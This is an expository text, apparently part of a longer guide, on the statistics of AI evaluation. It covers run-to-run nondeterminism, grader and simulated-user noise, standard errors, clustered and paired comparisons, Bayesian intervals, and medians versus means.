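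Rounding causes some of the differences between runs. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs a vast number of additions for every token. If the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then changes too.

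A language model's answer to the same request can vary with how busy the server is, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which numbers are added. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the paper rejects this explanation for the normal operation of language models, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. The company asked a Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the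 order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on scores by running four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the variation vanished. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

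Their evidence for runs with random sampling is weaker. When they averaged 16 runs on AIME'24, the same model's mean varied between hardware set-ups by 1.7 points with 16-bit numbers and 1.2 points with 32-bit numbers, so much of the variation was probably ordinary sampling noise. With 64 runs, the mean varied more with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers. On MATH500, though, the spread was smaller with 32-bit numbers for all four models.

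If buyers will use a system through the same busy service, they will encounter rounding differences too, so those differences are part of the system's performance. For a researcher comparing two sets of model parameters, the differences are measurement error, and most can be removed if the researcher accepts slower runs or higher memory use. Removing the differences caused by batching does not make results identical on different types of processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that makes them identical by restricting the calculations to operations that every processor rounds in the same way.

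### Tools, machines and simulated users

An agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer where it works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources. The strictest setting shut down a task's container (its isolated share of a computer) if it exceeded the recommended resources even for a moment. Under that setting, infrastructure errors ended 5.8 per cent of runs, compared with 0.5 per cent without a limit, and the success rate was 6 percentage points lower.

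Up to about three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mostly prevented accidental shutdowns, and the success rate changed no more than chance could explain. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing large software libraries, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit, while others write the necessary mathematical code themselves. Accidental shutdowns are a fault in the test setup, but a memory limit that rules out some solutions is part of the task, so changing it changes the skill being measured. Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to choose limits that rarely affect the result, and gives agents eight hours for every task.

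Simulated users add another source of chance. Benchmarks for customer-service agents often use a second language model to play the customer, and its replies vary from run to run. It can also make mistakes, such as straying from its assigned goal. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of this type, a language model reviewed one agent's conversations with two candidate customer models. It found customer errors serious enough to affect the result in 23.9 per cent of conversations with one model and 50 per cent with the other. When *UserProxyBench* (2026) changed only the model that played the user, the agent's mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

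The effect is not always so large. For a coding agent in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation across different user models was 2.2 points on one measure and 1.4 on another, and a manual review found only four incorrect replies out of 312. The agent still scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. Real customers differ in patience and clarity, so handling that variation is part of the skill being measured. A simulated customer's failure to follow its script is measurement error, but it also raises or lowers the agent's score.

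### The grader

A language model that grades essays, reports or conversations may give different verdicts on the same work, whereas automated tests usually give the same one. To measure this source of variation separately, a tester can grade the system's finished work more than once. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Into the Unknown* with 52 scientific papers written by AI agents. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5 per cent of the papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 per cent. But Claude was more consistent on the individual questions of the grading scheme. A paper passes a stage only if it passes every question in it, so one changed answer can reverse the verdict, and Claude's changes apparently fell more often on questions that decided the verdict.

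The grader's share of the total variation differs between tests. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) compared three complete repetitions of a benchmark with three gradings of fixed work, for two models. The standard deviation was 1.21 points for complete repetitions and 0.95 for regrading alone with the first model, and 0.70 and 0.79 with the second. The second model's scores seem to vary more under regrading alone, even though a complete repetition includes the grading. Three repetitions are too few to measure a standard deviation well, so these figures support only the conclusion that the two sources are of similar size. In *AgentLens*, by contrast, about 60 per cent of the variation came from whether the agent's work passed formal verification. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7 per cent of the variance in single grades to differences between repeated gradings of the same question.

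Grader noise belongs to the instrument, and averaging does not always make it harmless. Suppose a grader wrongly passes a failed run with probability a and wrongly fails a successful one with probability b. A system with success probability p then has an expected score of

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a

With both error rates at 10 per cent, a system that truly succeeds 90 per cent of the time averages 82 per cent, and one that succeeds 20 per cent of the time averages 26 per cent. More runs bring the estimates closer to these averages, not to the true rates. The order of the two systems stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 70 percentage points to 56.

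### Fixed choices

Repeating a test averages out only what changes between repetitions. Each component also involves choices that the tester makes once:

| Component | Can vary between repeated runs | Stays the same unless the tester changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | The problem or level drawn | The generator that produces it |
| System | The tokens drawn | Temperature, prompt wording, harness |
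| Arithmetic | Server load and batch size | Number format |
| Machines | Brief memory spikes, slow connections | Memory and time limits |
| Simulated user | The replies drawn | The model that plays the user |
| Grader | The verdict drawn | The grading model and its instructions |

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, builds a statistical model of such choices. He treats prompt wording as a random draw from all the wordings that ask for the same thing. A simplified version of his formula, for V wordings with R runs of each, is

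variance of the average = (variance between wordings) / V + (variance between runs) / (V × R)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between wordings and 2 points between runs with the same wording. The average of a hundred runs with a single wording then has a standard deviation of about 3 points, because more runs don't reduce the variation between wordings. Splitting the hundred runs evenly across ten wordings reduces the standard deviation of the average to about 1 point. If users will phrase their requests in many ways, the second design also comes closer to measuring the skill they care about.

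Wording matters much more on some tests than on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found average accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent across four wordings. On a safety benchmark, wording and repeated calls to the same grader each accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in the overall score, while the choice of grading model accounted for 43.8 per cent. Repeating the grading many times with one model would therefore have removed almost none of the uncertainty.

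The instructions to a grader are another fixed choice. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing a grading model's temperature shifted its agreement with the correct verdicts by at most 0.6 points, while replacing a structured grading scheme with a one-sentence instruction lowered it by 4.8 to 6.5 points. The size of this effect changed with other combinations of models, and on hard questions its direction changed too. Graders also differ in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two models that agreed equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. According to the paper, averaging repeated grades from one of these models makes the score more precise but does not remove its bias.

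### Runs that are not independent

Ten runs give ten runs' worth of information only if they are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probabilities for the others. Runs are not independent if the agent carries its notes from one to the next, or if an earlier run leaves files behind on a shared machine. If the testing software caches responses, returning the stored one whenever the same prompt comes up, ten apparent runs may be ten copies of one. Reusing the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, can have the same effect.

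Runs can also share conditions without exchanging any information. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because busy services respond more slowly, but it did not measure the effect. Ten runs in the same busy hour would all be affected, so Anthropic recommends spreading runs across different times and days.

If every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ and each run has variance σ², the average of n runs has variance

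σ² × (1/n + ρ × (n − 1)/n)

When the correlation between runs is ρ = 0.2, ten runs are about as informative as 3.6 independent runs, and no number of runs is more informative than five independent ones. The hidden fault that makes every use of a system fail is the extreme case, ρ = 1, in which a thousand runs are no more informative than one.

Runs can also differ because the service changed during the test, so earlier and later runs measure different versions of it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an upgrade within one family of grading models shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale, and another model version became unavailable partway through the study. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts that occurred. Testers can check the system under test in the same way, by repeating a few fixed tasks at intervals and separating the results from before and after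 any shift.

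## Estimating the average from a limited number of runs

The average score from ten independent runs of the same task is an estimate of the expected score. The estimate is likely to be closer when the scores vary less and when there are more runs.

### The standard error

Let R₁ to Rₙ be the results of n independent runs, each with mean m and variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean, whose square root σ is the standard deviation). Variances of independent quantities add up, so the total R₁ + … + Rₙ has variance nσ². Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², so the average has variance σ²/n. The square root of this is the standard error:

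standard error = σ / √n

Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs. For systems A, B and C in the earlier table, σ is about 3.5, 45.8 and 75 points. After ten runs the standard errors are 1.1, 14.5 and 23.7 points, so ten runs are plenty for A and far too few for C. On a pass/fail task with success probability p, σ² is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half.

A tester doesn't know σ and has to estimate it from the same scores. The usual estimate, s, comes from adding up the squared distances of the scores from their average, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is then

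average ± 1.96 × s / √n

If many testers repeated the whole procedure, about 95 per cent of their intervals should contain m. The share that actually contain m is called the interval's *coverage*. The number 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that the average of many independent scores approximately follows.

### Two kinds of variation in a benchmark score

A benchmark score is an average over both tasks and runs. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) work out the variance of this overall average in two steps for a pass/fail benchmark with M tasks and N runs per task.

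1. If task i has success probability pᵢ, the average of its N runs varies around pᵢ with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Let W be the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks. Averaging over M tasks divides the variance by M, which leaves W/(N × M).
2. If the tasks are themselves a random sample from a larger population, another sample would have had easier or harder tasks. Let B be the variance of the success probabilities in that population. The choice of tasks then adds B/M.

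For the population of tasks, the two parts together give

variance of the benchmark score = (B + W/N) / M

More runs reduce only the W term, while more tasks reduce both terms. For the fixed set of M tasks, the B term disappears, and enough runs can make the error as small as the tester likes.

Two imaginary benchmarks, each with 500 tasks and a mean success probability of 0.5, show how much the difference matters. In the "even" benchmark, every task has a success probability of 0.5, so B is 0 and W is 0.25. In the "split" benchmark, half the tasks have a success probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, so B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points.

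| Benchmark | Runs per task | Error for these 500 tasks | Error for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Even | 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Split | 1 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| Split | 10 | 0.42 | 1.84 |

With one run per task, the population error is √(0.25/500), or 2.24 points, in both cases. Ten runs per task reduce it by more than two thirds on the even benchmark but by less than a fifth on the split one, where even an unlimited number of runs would leave an error of 1.79 points. A tester can't distinguish the two cases from a single pass, because both produce about 250 successes and 250 failures.

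Which error to report depends on the claim. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) recommends using the fixed tasks as the target when reporting a score on a published benchmark or comparing two models on it, and the population when the tasks stand in for others like them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true/false questions, where one model always answers 50 correctly and another always answers 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions. But the number of correct answers would vary with a standard deviation of about 5 from one random set of questions to the next, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model would do better on other questions. Wang thinks the population is the right target for most benchmarks, with exceptions such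 as a driving test whose questions are public.

The formula for the population assumes that the tasks were sampled from it at random. Benchmark designers usually choose tasks deliberately, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Why pooling all the runs gives the wrong error

Pooling ten runs on each of 500 tasks as if they were single runs on 5,000 independent tasks gives a standard error of √(0.25/5000), or 0.71 points, for both benchmarks. For the split benchmark, that is 1.7 times too large if the claim concerns the 500 tasks and 2.6 times too small if it concerns the population. Ye cites a study of repeated code tests in which the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the tasks tested and about half as wide as it should have been for the population. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with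 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, pooling gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation for the population gave 7.3.

To estimate the population error correctly, the tester averages the runs of each task, then divides the standard deviation of the M task averages by √M. This works for any number of runs per task. To estimate the error for the fixed tasks, the tester instead measures how much each task's runs vary around that task's average.

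A cruder method for the fixed tasks is to take the standard deviation of the scores from whole benchmark passes. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks and five passes, the variance estimate from this method was about 500 times more variable than the other method's estimate. However, only the scores of whole passes reveal problems that affect a whole pass at once, such as a slow server.

### Where to spend the runs

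For a tester interested in the population of tasks, running new tasks is at least as good as repeating the same ones. Running 5,000 different tasks once each would give an error of 0.71 points on either benchmark, whereas running 500 tasks ten times each gives that error only on the even one. Most real benchmarks fall between these two. In an example by Miller, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run per task cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

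Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80 per cent of the variance on MMLU. His method for dividing up a testing budget therefore adds questions first, then other prompt wordings once the questions run out. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives similar advice for tests in which a model writes code in one attempt. It recommends making two or three runs per task to measure the two kinds of variance, then using the rest of the budget for new tasks.

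But new tasks can be much more expensive than new runs. CUAD, a collection of 510 labelled legal documents for testing language models, cost an estimated $2 million, according to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025).

If only the fixed tasks matter, a tester can estimate the average more precisely by giving more runs to tasks whose scores vary more. A task that the system always solves needs no repeats. The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, makes the number of runs on each task proportional to the standard deviation of its score. Suppose a system always solves half the tasks and solves each of the others with probability 0.5. Moving all the runs to the uncertain half doubles the runs there and halves the variance of the overall average.

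Testers don't know these standard deviations in advance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) therefore proposes a few trial runs on every task, then more runs on the tasks whose trial results varied most. The final estimate stays unbiased if the tester decides before the evaluation how much weight to give the trial runs.

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) describes a method for testing a model on only some of the questions. It uses earlier models' results to choose those questions and to predict the answers. On two collections of benchmarks, the method needed up to five times fewer questions than random selection to give equally narrow intervals.

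### Tasks that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage of text. A system that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so the group carries less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller corrects for this with *clustered standard errors*:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs of different tasks in the same group

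Here n is the number of tasks, sᵢ is the score on task i and s̄ is the average score. When the scores in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only a tenth larger than the ordinary one.

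Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many small tests from GSM-Symbolic, in which each school maths problem is a template with interchangeable names and numbers. When a test had 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When the 100 problems were ten versions of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but in the second they contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

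The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (V − 1)ρ, where V is the number of tasks per source and ρ is the correlation between tasks from the same source. It has the same form as the formula for correlated runs. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8. On the problems Qiu had set aside for checking, it grew by a factor of 3.5. The tests with 100 templates used a large share of the available templates, so those tests differed less from each other than the textbook formula assumes. A formula that took this into account predicted the increase almost exactly.

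Clustered standard errors are reliable only with a reasonable number of groups. A related method, which resamples whole groups from the test results, had coverage of 85 per cent with ten templates. With 40 tasks from two of the software projects in SWE-Bench-Verified, its coverage was 53 per cent, and with 40 tasks from a single project it was zero, because one project contains no information about differences between projects. Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as the published results of earlier systems, and widens the interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93 and 98 per cent. Tasks from the same software project were only weakly related, with a ρ of about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

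### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

If two systems take different random samples of tasks, their errors are independent, and the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If they take the same tasks, the tester can subtract one system's score from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the average difference. Anything that makes a task easier or harder for both systems cancels out. This is a *paired comparison*, and the variance of the difference becomes

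(D + W_A/N + W_B/N) / M

where D is the variance, across tasks, of the gap between the two systems' success probabilities, and W_A and W_B are their within-task variances.

Suppose two systems each have a success probability of 0.9 on the same half of the split benchmark and 0.1 on the other half, so D is 0. With one run per task, the paired standard error is 1.90 points, compared with 3.16 for two separate samples. With ten runs per task, the paired error falls to 0.60 points, while the unpaired error falls only to 2.60. Repeated runs are therefore much more useful in a paired comparison than for estimating one system's score. If each system instead succeeded mainly where the other fails, D would be 0.64, and the paired error with one run per task would be 4.05 points, larger than the unpaired 3.16.

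Real language models resemble the first case more than the second. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions. In most paired comparisons, randomness in the models' answers contributed more of the remaining error than the choice of questions did. This finding is compatible with Messing's result on MMLU, where differences between questions dominated, because pairing removes most of those differences.

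On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of a typical pair of models with one run per problem can establish a difference only if it is at least 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Whether random answers or the choice of questions contributes more error depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, random answers contributed more at a temperature of 0.8, and the choice of questions contributed more at 0.2. Wang's data cover only tests scored as right or wrong, and the analysis does not correct for related questions.

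Pairing requires the results on individual tasks, which developers often don't publish. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) had only the overall MMLU scores of nine models and therefore used unpaired tests. Comparing each model with every other takes 36 tests. By a common convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if all nine models were equally good, about two of the 36 differences would be significant on average. Chandrahas corrected for this with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the difference that chance would least often produce, then relaxes the threshold step by step for the others.

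Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were then not significant, even though MMLU has 14,042 questions. Each of the three was more than twice its standard error, so it would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas expects that a paired analysis would find at most three gaps that are not significant.

### How many tasks a two-point difference takes

A tester can estimate before the evaluation whether it will be large enough. The usual standard is 80 per cent *power*, meaning that if a difference of a given size exists, the evaluation has an 80 per cent chance of finding it significant. An observed difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For four out of five observed differences to exceed that limit, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true difference δ equal to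 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of tasks gives Miller's formula:

M = 7.85 × (D + W_A/N + W_B/N) / δ²

Suppose both systems have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and these probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 between the systems. Then D is 1/12, and W_A and W_B are each 1/6. To detect a two-point difference (δ = 0.02), a paired comparison needs about 8,180 tasks with one run each, about 2,290 with ten runs each, and about 1,640 even with unlimited runs.

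Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks with unlimited runs, and recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for D, while the stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 tasks. The recommendation is still reasonable because real evaluations have a limited number of runs and therefore need more tasks.

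Under the same assumptions, a 500-task benchmark can detect a population difference of 8.1 points with one run per task and 4.3 with ten. It cannot reliably detect a two-point difference with any number of runs. But if we only want to know which system is better on those 500 tasks, D no longer applies, and 14 runs per task for each system are enough.

On a small benchmark, it can take many runs to tell which of two models has the higher average success probability on its problems. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated two models with average success probabilities of 60.8 and 62.1 per cent on 30 fixed problems. After each model had attempted every problem 80 times, the better model had the higher average score in 84 per cent of simulations. Raising this to 95 per cent took about 199 attempts per problem, or nearly 6,000 runs per model.

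### Intervals for small samples

The interval of 1.96 standard errors assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve and that s is close to σ. Both assumptions can fail when there are few results. If a system passes all ten of its runs, s is 0 and the 95 per cent interval contains only the value 100 per cent, yet a system with a success probability of 0.9 passes all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If a system passes 19 runs out of 20, the interval extends to 104.8 per cent.

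Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true value by simulating 80,000 pass/fail evaluations with 3, 10, 30 or 100 tasks, each with a known success probability. Even with 100 tasks, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time, and they did so less often with fewer tasks. Bootstrap intervals, which are based on how much the average varies across many new samples drawn from the observed results, also contained the true value less than 95 per cent of the time.

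The Wilson interval is one of two other methods that did well. It includes every success probability that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that probability rather than from the observed rate. After ten successes in ten runs, the interval is 72 to 100 per cent.

The other method is Bayesian. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the success probability before seeing any results. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S successes in n runs, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is a Beta distribution:

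Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), with mean (S + 1)/(n + 2)

The 95 per cent *credible interval* leaves out 2.5 per cent of the posterior at each end. Ten successes in ten runs give a posterior mean of 92 per cent and an interval from 72 to 99.8 per cent. If the prior is right, the success probability has a 95 per cent chance of being in this interval. An ordinary confidence interval does not support that conclusion.

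Bowyer and colleagues also simulated groups of related tasks and paired comparisons. Bayesian methods built for those cases gave intervals with close to the right coverage even in small samples, while the alternatives they tried did not. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods by drawing the true success probabilities from the same uniform prior that the single-system analysis assumed. In further tests with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

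The best method can depend on sample size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, but finds that a Bayesian method for paired pass/fail results performs worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

### Bayesian estimates from repeated runs

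Hariri and colleagues extend the Bayesian method to several runs per task and to graded scores. For each task, they add one imaginary result in every scoring category to the observed results and average them all. Suppose ten runs produce two wrong answers worth 0, three partly correct ones worth ½ and five correct ones worth 1. The plain average is 0.65. With one imaginary result added to each category, the counts become 3, 4 and 6, and the average is (4 × ½ + 6 × 1)/13, or about 0.62. They then use formulas for the posterior mean and standard deviation to calculate an estimate and an interval for the whole benchmark.

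With this uniform prior, systems always rank in the same order as they do by their plain averages, but the estimates can be far off when there are few runs. Suppose a system runs once on each of 30 pass/fail tasks and succeeds on 27. Each success becomes 2/3 and each failure 1/3, so the estimate for the benchmark is 63 per cent instead of 90. This happens because assuming a separate uniform distribution for every task amounts to assuming that the average over 30 tasks is close to one half. Bowyer and colleagues apply a single uniform prior to the overall success rate, which gives 87.5 per cent for the same results. With 80 runs per task, the problem almost disappears, and a plain average of 90 per cent becomes 89.

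Hariri and colleagues ran 20 language models 80 times on each of four sets of competition maths problems. On the AIME'25 set, the posterior intervals separated the models into only 11 distinct ranks. They also tested how quickly the ranking of 11 of the models settled into its final order. With the Bayesian estimate or the plain average, this took about 27 runs on average on one set and 44 on another, and on AIME'25 the order had often still not settled after 80. Rankings by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, took longer. This comparison favours the average over pass@k, because the final order was itself the ranking by average score after 80 runs. The intervals apply only to the problems tested, not to similar ones.

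### When the sample misses a rare score

All these pass/fail methods benefit from knowing the possible scores in advance. System C scores 50 in nine runs out of ten and 300 in the tenth, but a tester who has seen only scores of 50 may not know that 300 is possible. Ten runs miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. These are the possible results of a ten-run test:

| Scores of 300 in ten runs | Probability | Reported average |
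|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 75 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 100 |
| 3 or more | 0.07 | 125 or more |

Over many such tests, the reported averages have a mean of 75, so the method is unbiased. But about a third of testers report an average of 50 with a standard error of 0, and conclude that C is worse than system A, whose ten-run average is almost always close to 60. Across all tests, the usual 95 per cent interval contains the true mean only about 65 per cent of the time.

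The bootstrap cannot help after ten scores of 50, because every new sample drawn from them also averages 50. The interquartile mean would vary less from test to test, but it would estimate C's true interquartile mean, which is 50, rather than its average. A tester who knows from the scoring rules that C always scores either 50 or 300 can apply the Beta posterior to the probability of a 300. After ten scores of 50, this gives an estimated mean of 71 and a 95 per cent interval from about 51 to 121. A tester without that knowledge needs more runs, and 29 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one score of 300.

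## The median and trimmed averages

Summaries that give little or no weight to extreme scores, such as system C's rare 300s, are often easier to estimate than the mean, but they measure something other than the expected score.

Suppose eight runs of a game score 0, 0, 5, 20, 30, 60, 100 and 1,000. The mean is about 152, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. The *median* is the middle score after sorting. When the number of runs is even, it is the point halfway between the two middle scores, which are 20 and 30 here, so the median is 25. A *trimmed mean* drops the same fraction of scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one score from each end gives an average of about 36. Dropping a quarter of the scores from each end leaves 5, 20, 30 and 60, and their average, 28.75, is the *interquartile mean*. A trimmed mean that drops nothing is the ordinary mean, and one that drops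 all but the middle one or two scores is the median.

For systems A, B and C, the same rules apply to probability instead of runs. System B scores 0 with probability 0.3 and 100 with probability 0.7. Dropping the lowest quarter leaves 0.05 of the probability at 0, and dropping the highest quarter leaves 0.45 at 100. The interquartile mean is therefore 0.45 × 100 / 0.5 = 90.

| System | Mean | Mean after dropping 10% from each end | Interquartile mean | Median |
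|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
| C | 75 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

C comes first on the mean and last on everything else, because dropping the top tenth removes every score of 300.

Often the number of runs is not divisible by four. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) rounds down the number of runs to drop from each end, so with nine runs it drops the two best and the two worst and averages the other five. With three runs this rule drops nothing, so the "interquartile mean" is the ordinary mean. An exact version would keep four and a half of the nine runs by giving the third-lowest and third-highest scores a weight of 0.75 each. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) distinguishes the rounded version from the exact one. The difference between them matters mostly in small samples.

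### The case for the median

At least half of all runs score at or above the median. This isn't always true of the mean, which may also be a score that no run gets, such as system B's 70. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern when they trained DQN 1,000 times on Mountain Car, a simulated driving task. The average score was about −425, but the most common result was about −450, and some agents scored around −250. To show a representative agent, they suggest plotting the median agent's learning curve. This curve is often much more erratic than the average curve, because averaging smooths out the ups and downs of individual agents.

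A few extreme scores also barely change the median. If the 1,000 in the list of eight scores were a million, the mean would rise to about 125,000, but the median and the interquartile mean would stay the same. The median is useful even when the mean is infinite. The doubling game discussed earlier has a median of 3 points, and the version that always awards twice as many points has a median of 6, so the median ranks the two correctly.

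Stretching the score scale does not change which system has the higher median. Suppose one system scores 1 point in 40 per cent of runs and 100 in the rest, and another always scores 30. The table shows both systems in points and on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

| Summary | Variable system, points | Steady system, points | Variable system, log scale | Steady system, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
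| Mean | 60.4 | 30 | 1.20 | 1.48 |
| Interquartile mean | 70.3 | 30 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Median | 100 | 30 | 2.00 | 1.48 |

The change of scale reverses the order of the means and of the interquartile means, but not of the medians. However, the medians would also change order if the variable system scored 1 and 100 equally often, because the halfway convention would put its median at 50.5 points but at 1 on the logarithmic scale. A tester can avoid this by always reporting the lower of the two middle scores.

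### What the median ignores

System B would still have a median of 100 if its bad runs scored minus a million instead of 0, or if they made up 49 per cent of all runs instead of 30. The median also does not measure how good the better half of the runs is. The medians of a job's stages do not add up to the median of the whole job.

On a single pass/fail task, the interquartile mean gives a little more information than the median, which depends only on whether the success probability p is above one half. The interquartile mean is 0 when p is below 0.25, 1 when p is above 0.75, and 2p − 0.5 in between. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time therefore gets the same interquartile mean, 1, as one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time. Pooling the passes and fails from a whole benchmark gives the same formula, with p as the overall success rate, so the interquartile mean cannot distinguish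 between systems that pass more than three quarters of their runs.

The median can vary widely between small samples. A system that scores 100 in 55 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest has a median of 100, but about 37 per cent of testers who make eleven runs will report a median of 0. The median is also less precise than the mean when scores follow a bell curve. It then requires about 57 per cent more runs to reach the same standard error, while the interquartile mean requires about 20 per cent more. Both the median and the interquartile mean can be more precise than the mean when extreme scores are common.

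### Summarising over runs, tasks or both

With several runs on each of several tasks, a tester can summarise the runs of each task first and then combine the tasks, or pool all the scores and summarise them once. For the mean this makes no difference if every task has the same number of runs. For the median it can make a large one, as in this example with three runs on each of three tasks:

| Task | Scores | Mean | Median |
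|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 10, 80 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | 70, 80, 90 | 80 | 80 |

The median of the task medians is 10, the median of the task means is 30, and the median of all nine scores (the pooled median) is 60. A rival that scores 40 on every run beats this system on the median of task means and loses to it on the pooled median. The median of task means is the expected score on a typical task, whereas the pooled median is the typical score of a single attempt at a randomly chosen task. If a report gives "the median score" without the method of calculation, the number could be any of the three.

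The median of task means is also a biased estimate when there are few runs. Suppose one task always scores 60, and two others each score 0 or 100 with equal chance. The expected scores are 60, 50 and 50, so their median is 50. With one run per task, the observed median is 0 a quarter of the time, 60 half the time and 100 a quarter of the time, so it averages 55. Repeating the test many times and averaging the medians would not remove this bias, but more runs per task would reduce it.

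Grouping tasks changes how much each one counts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested game-playing agents on simplified versions of Atari games, with one to four versions per game. They averaged the versions of each game before taking the interquartile mean, so a game with four versions counted no more than a game with one.

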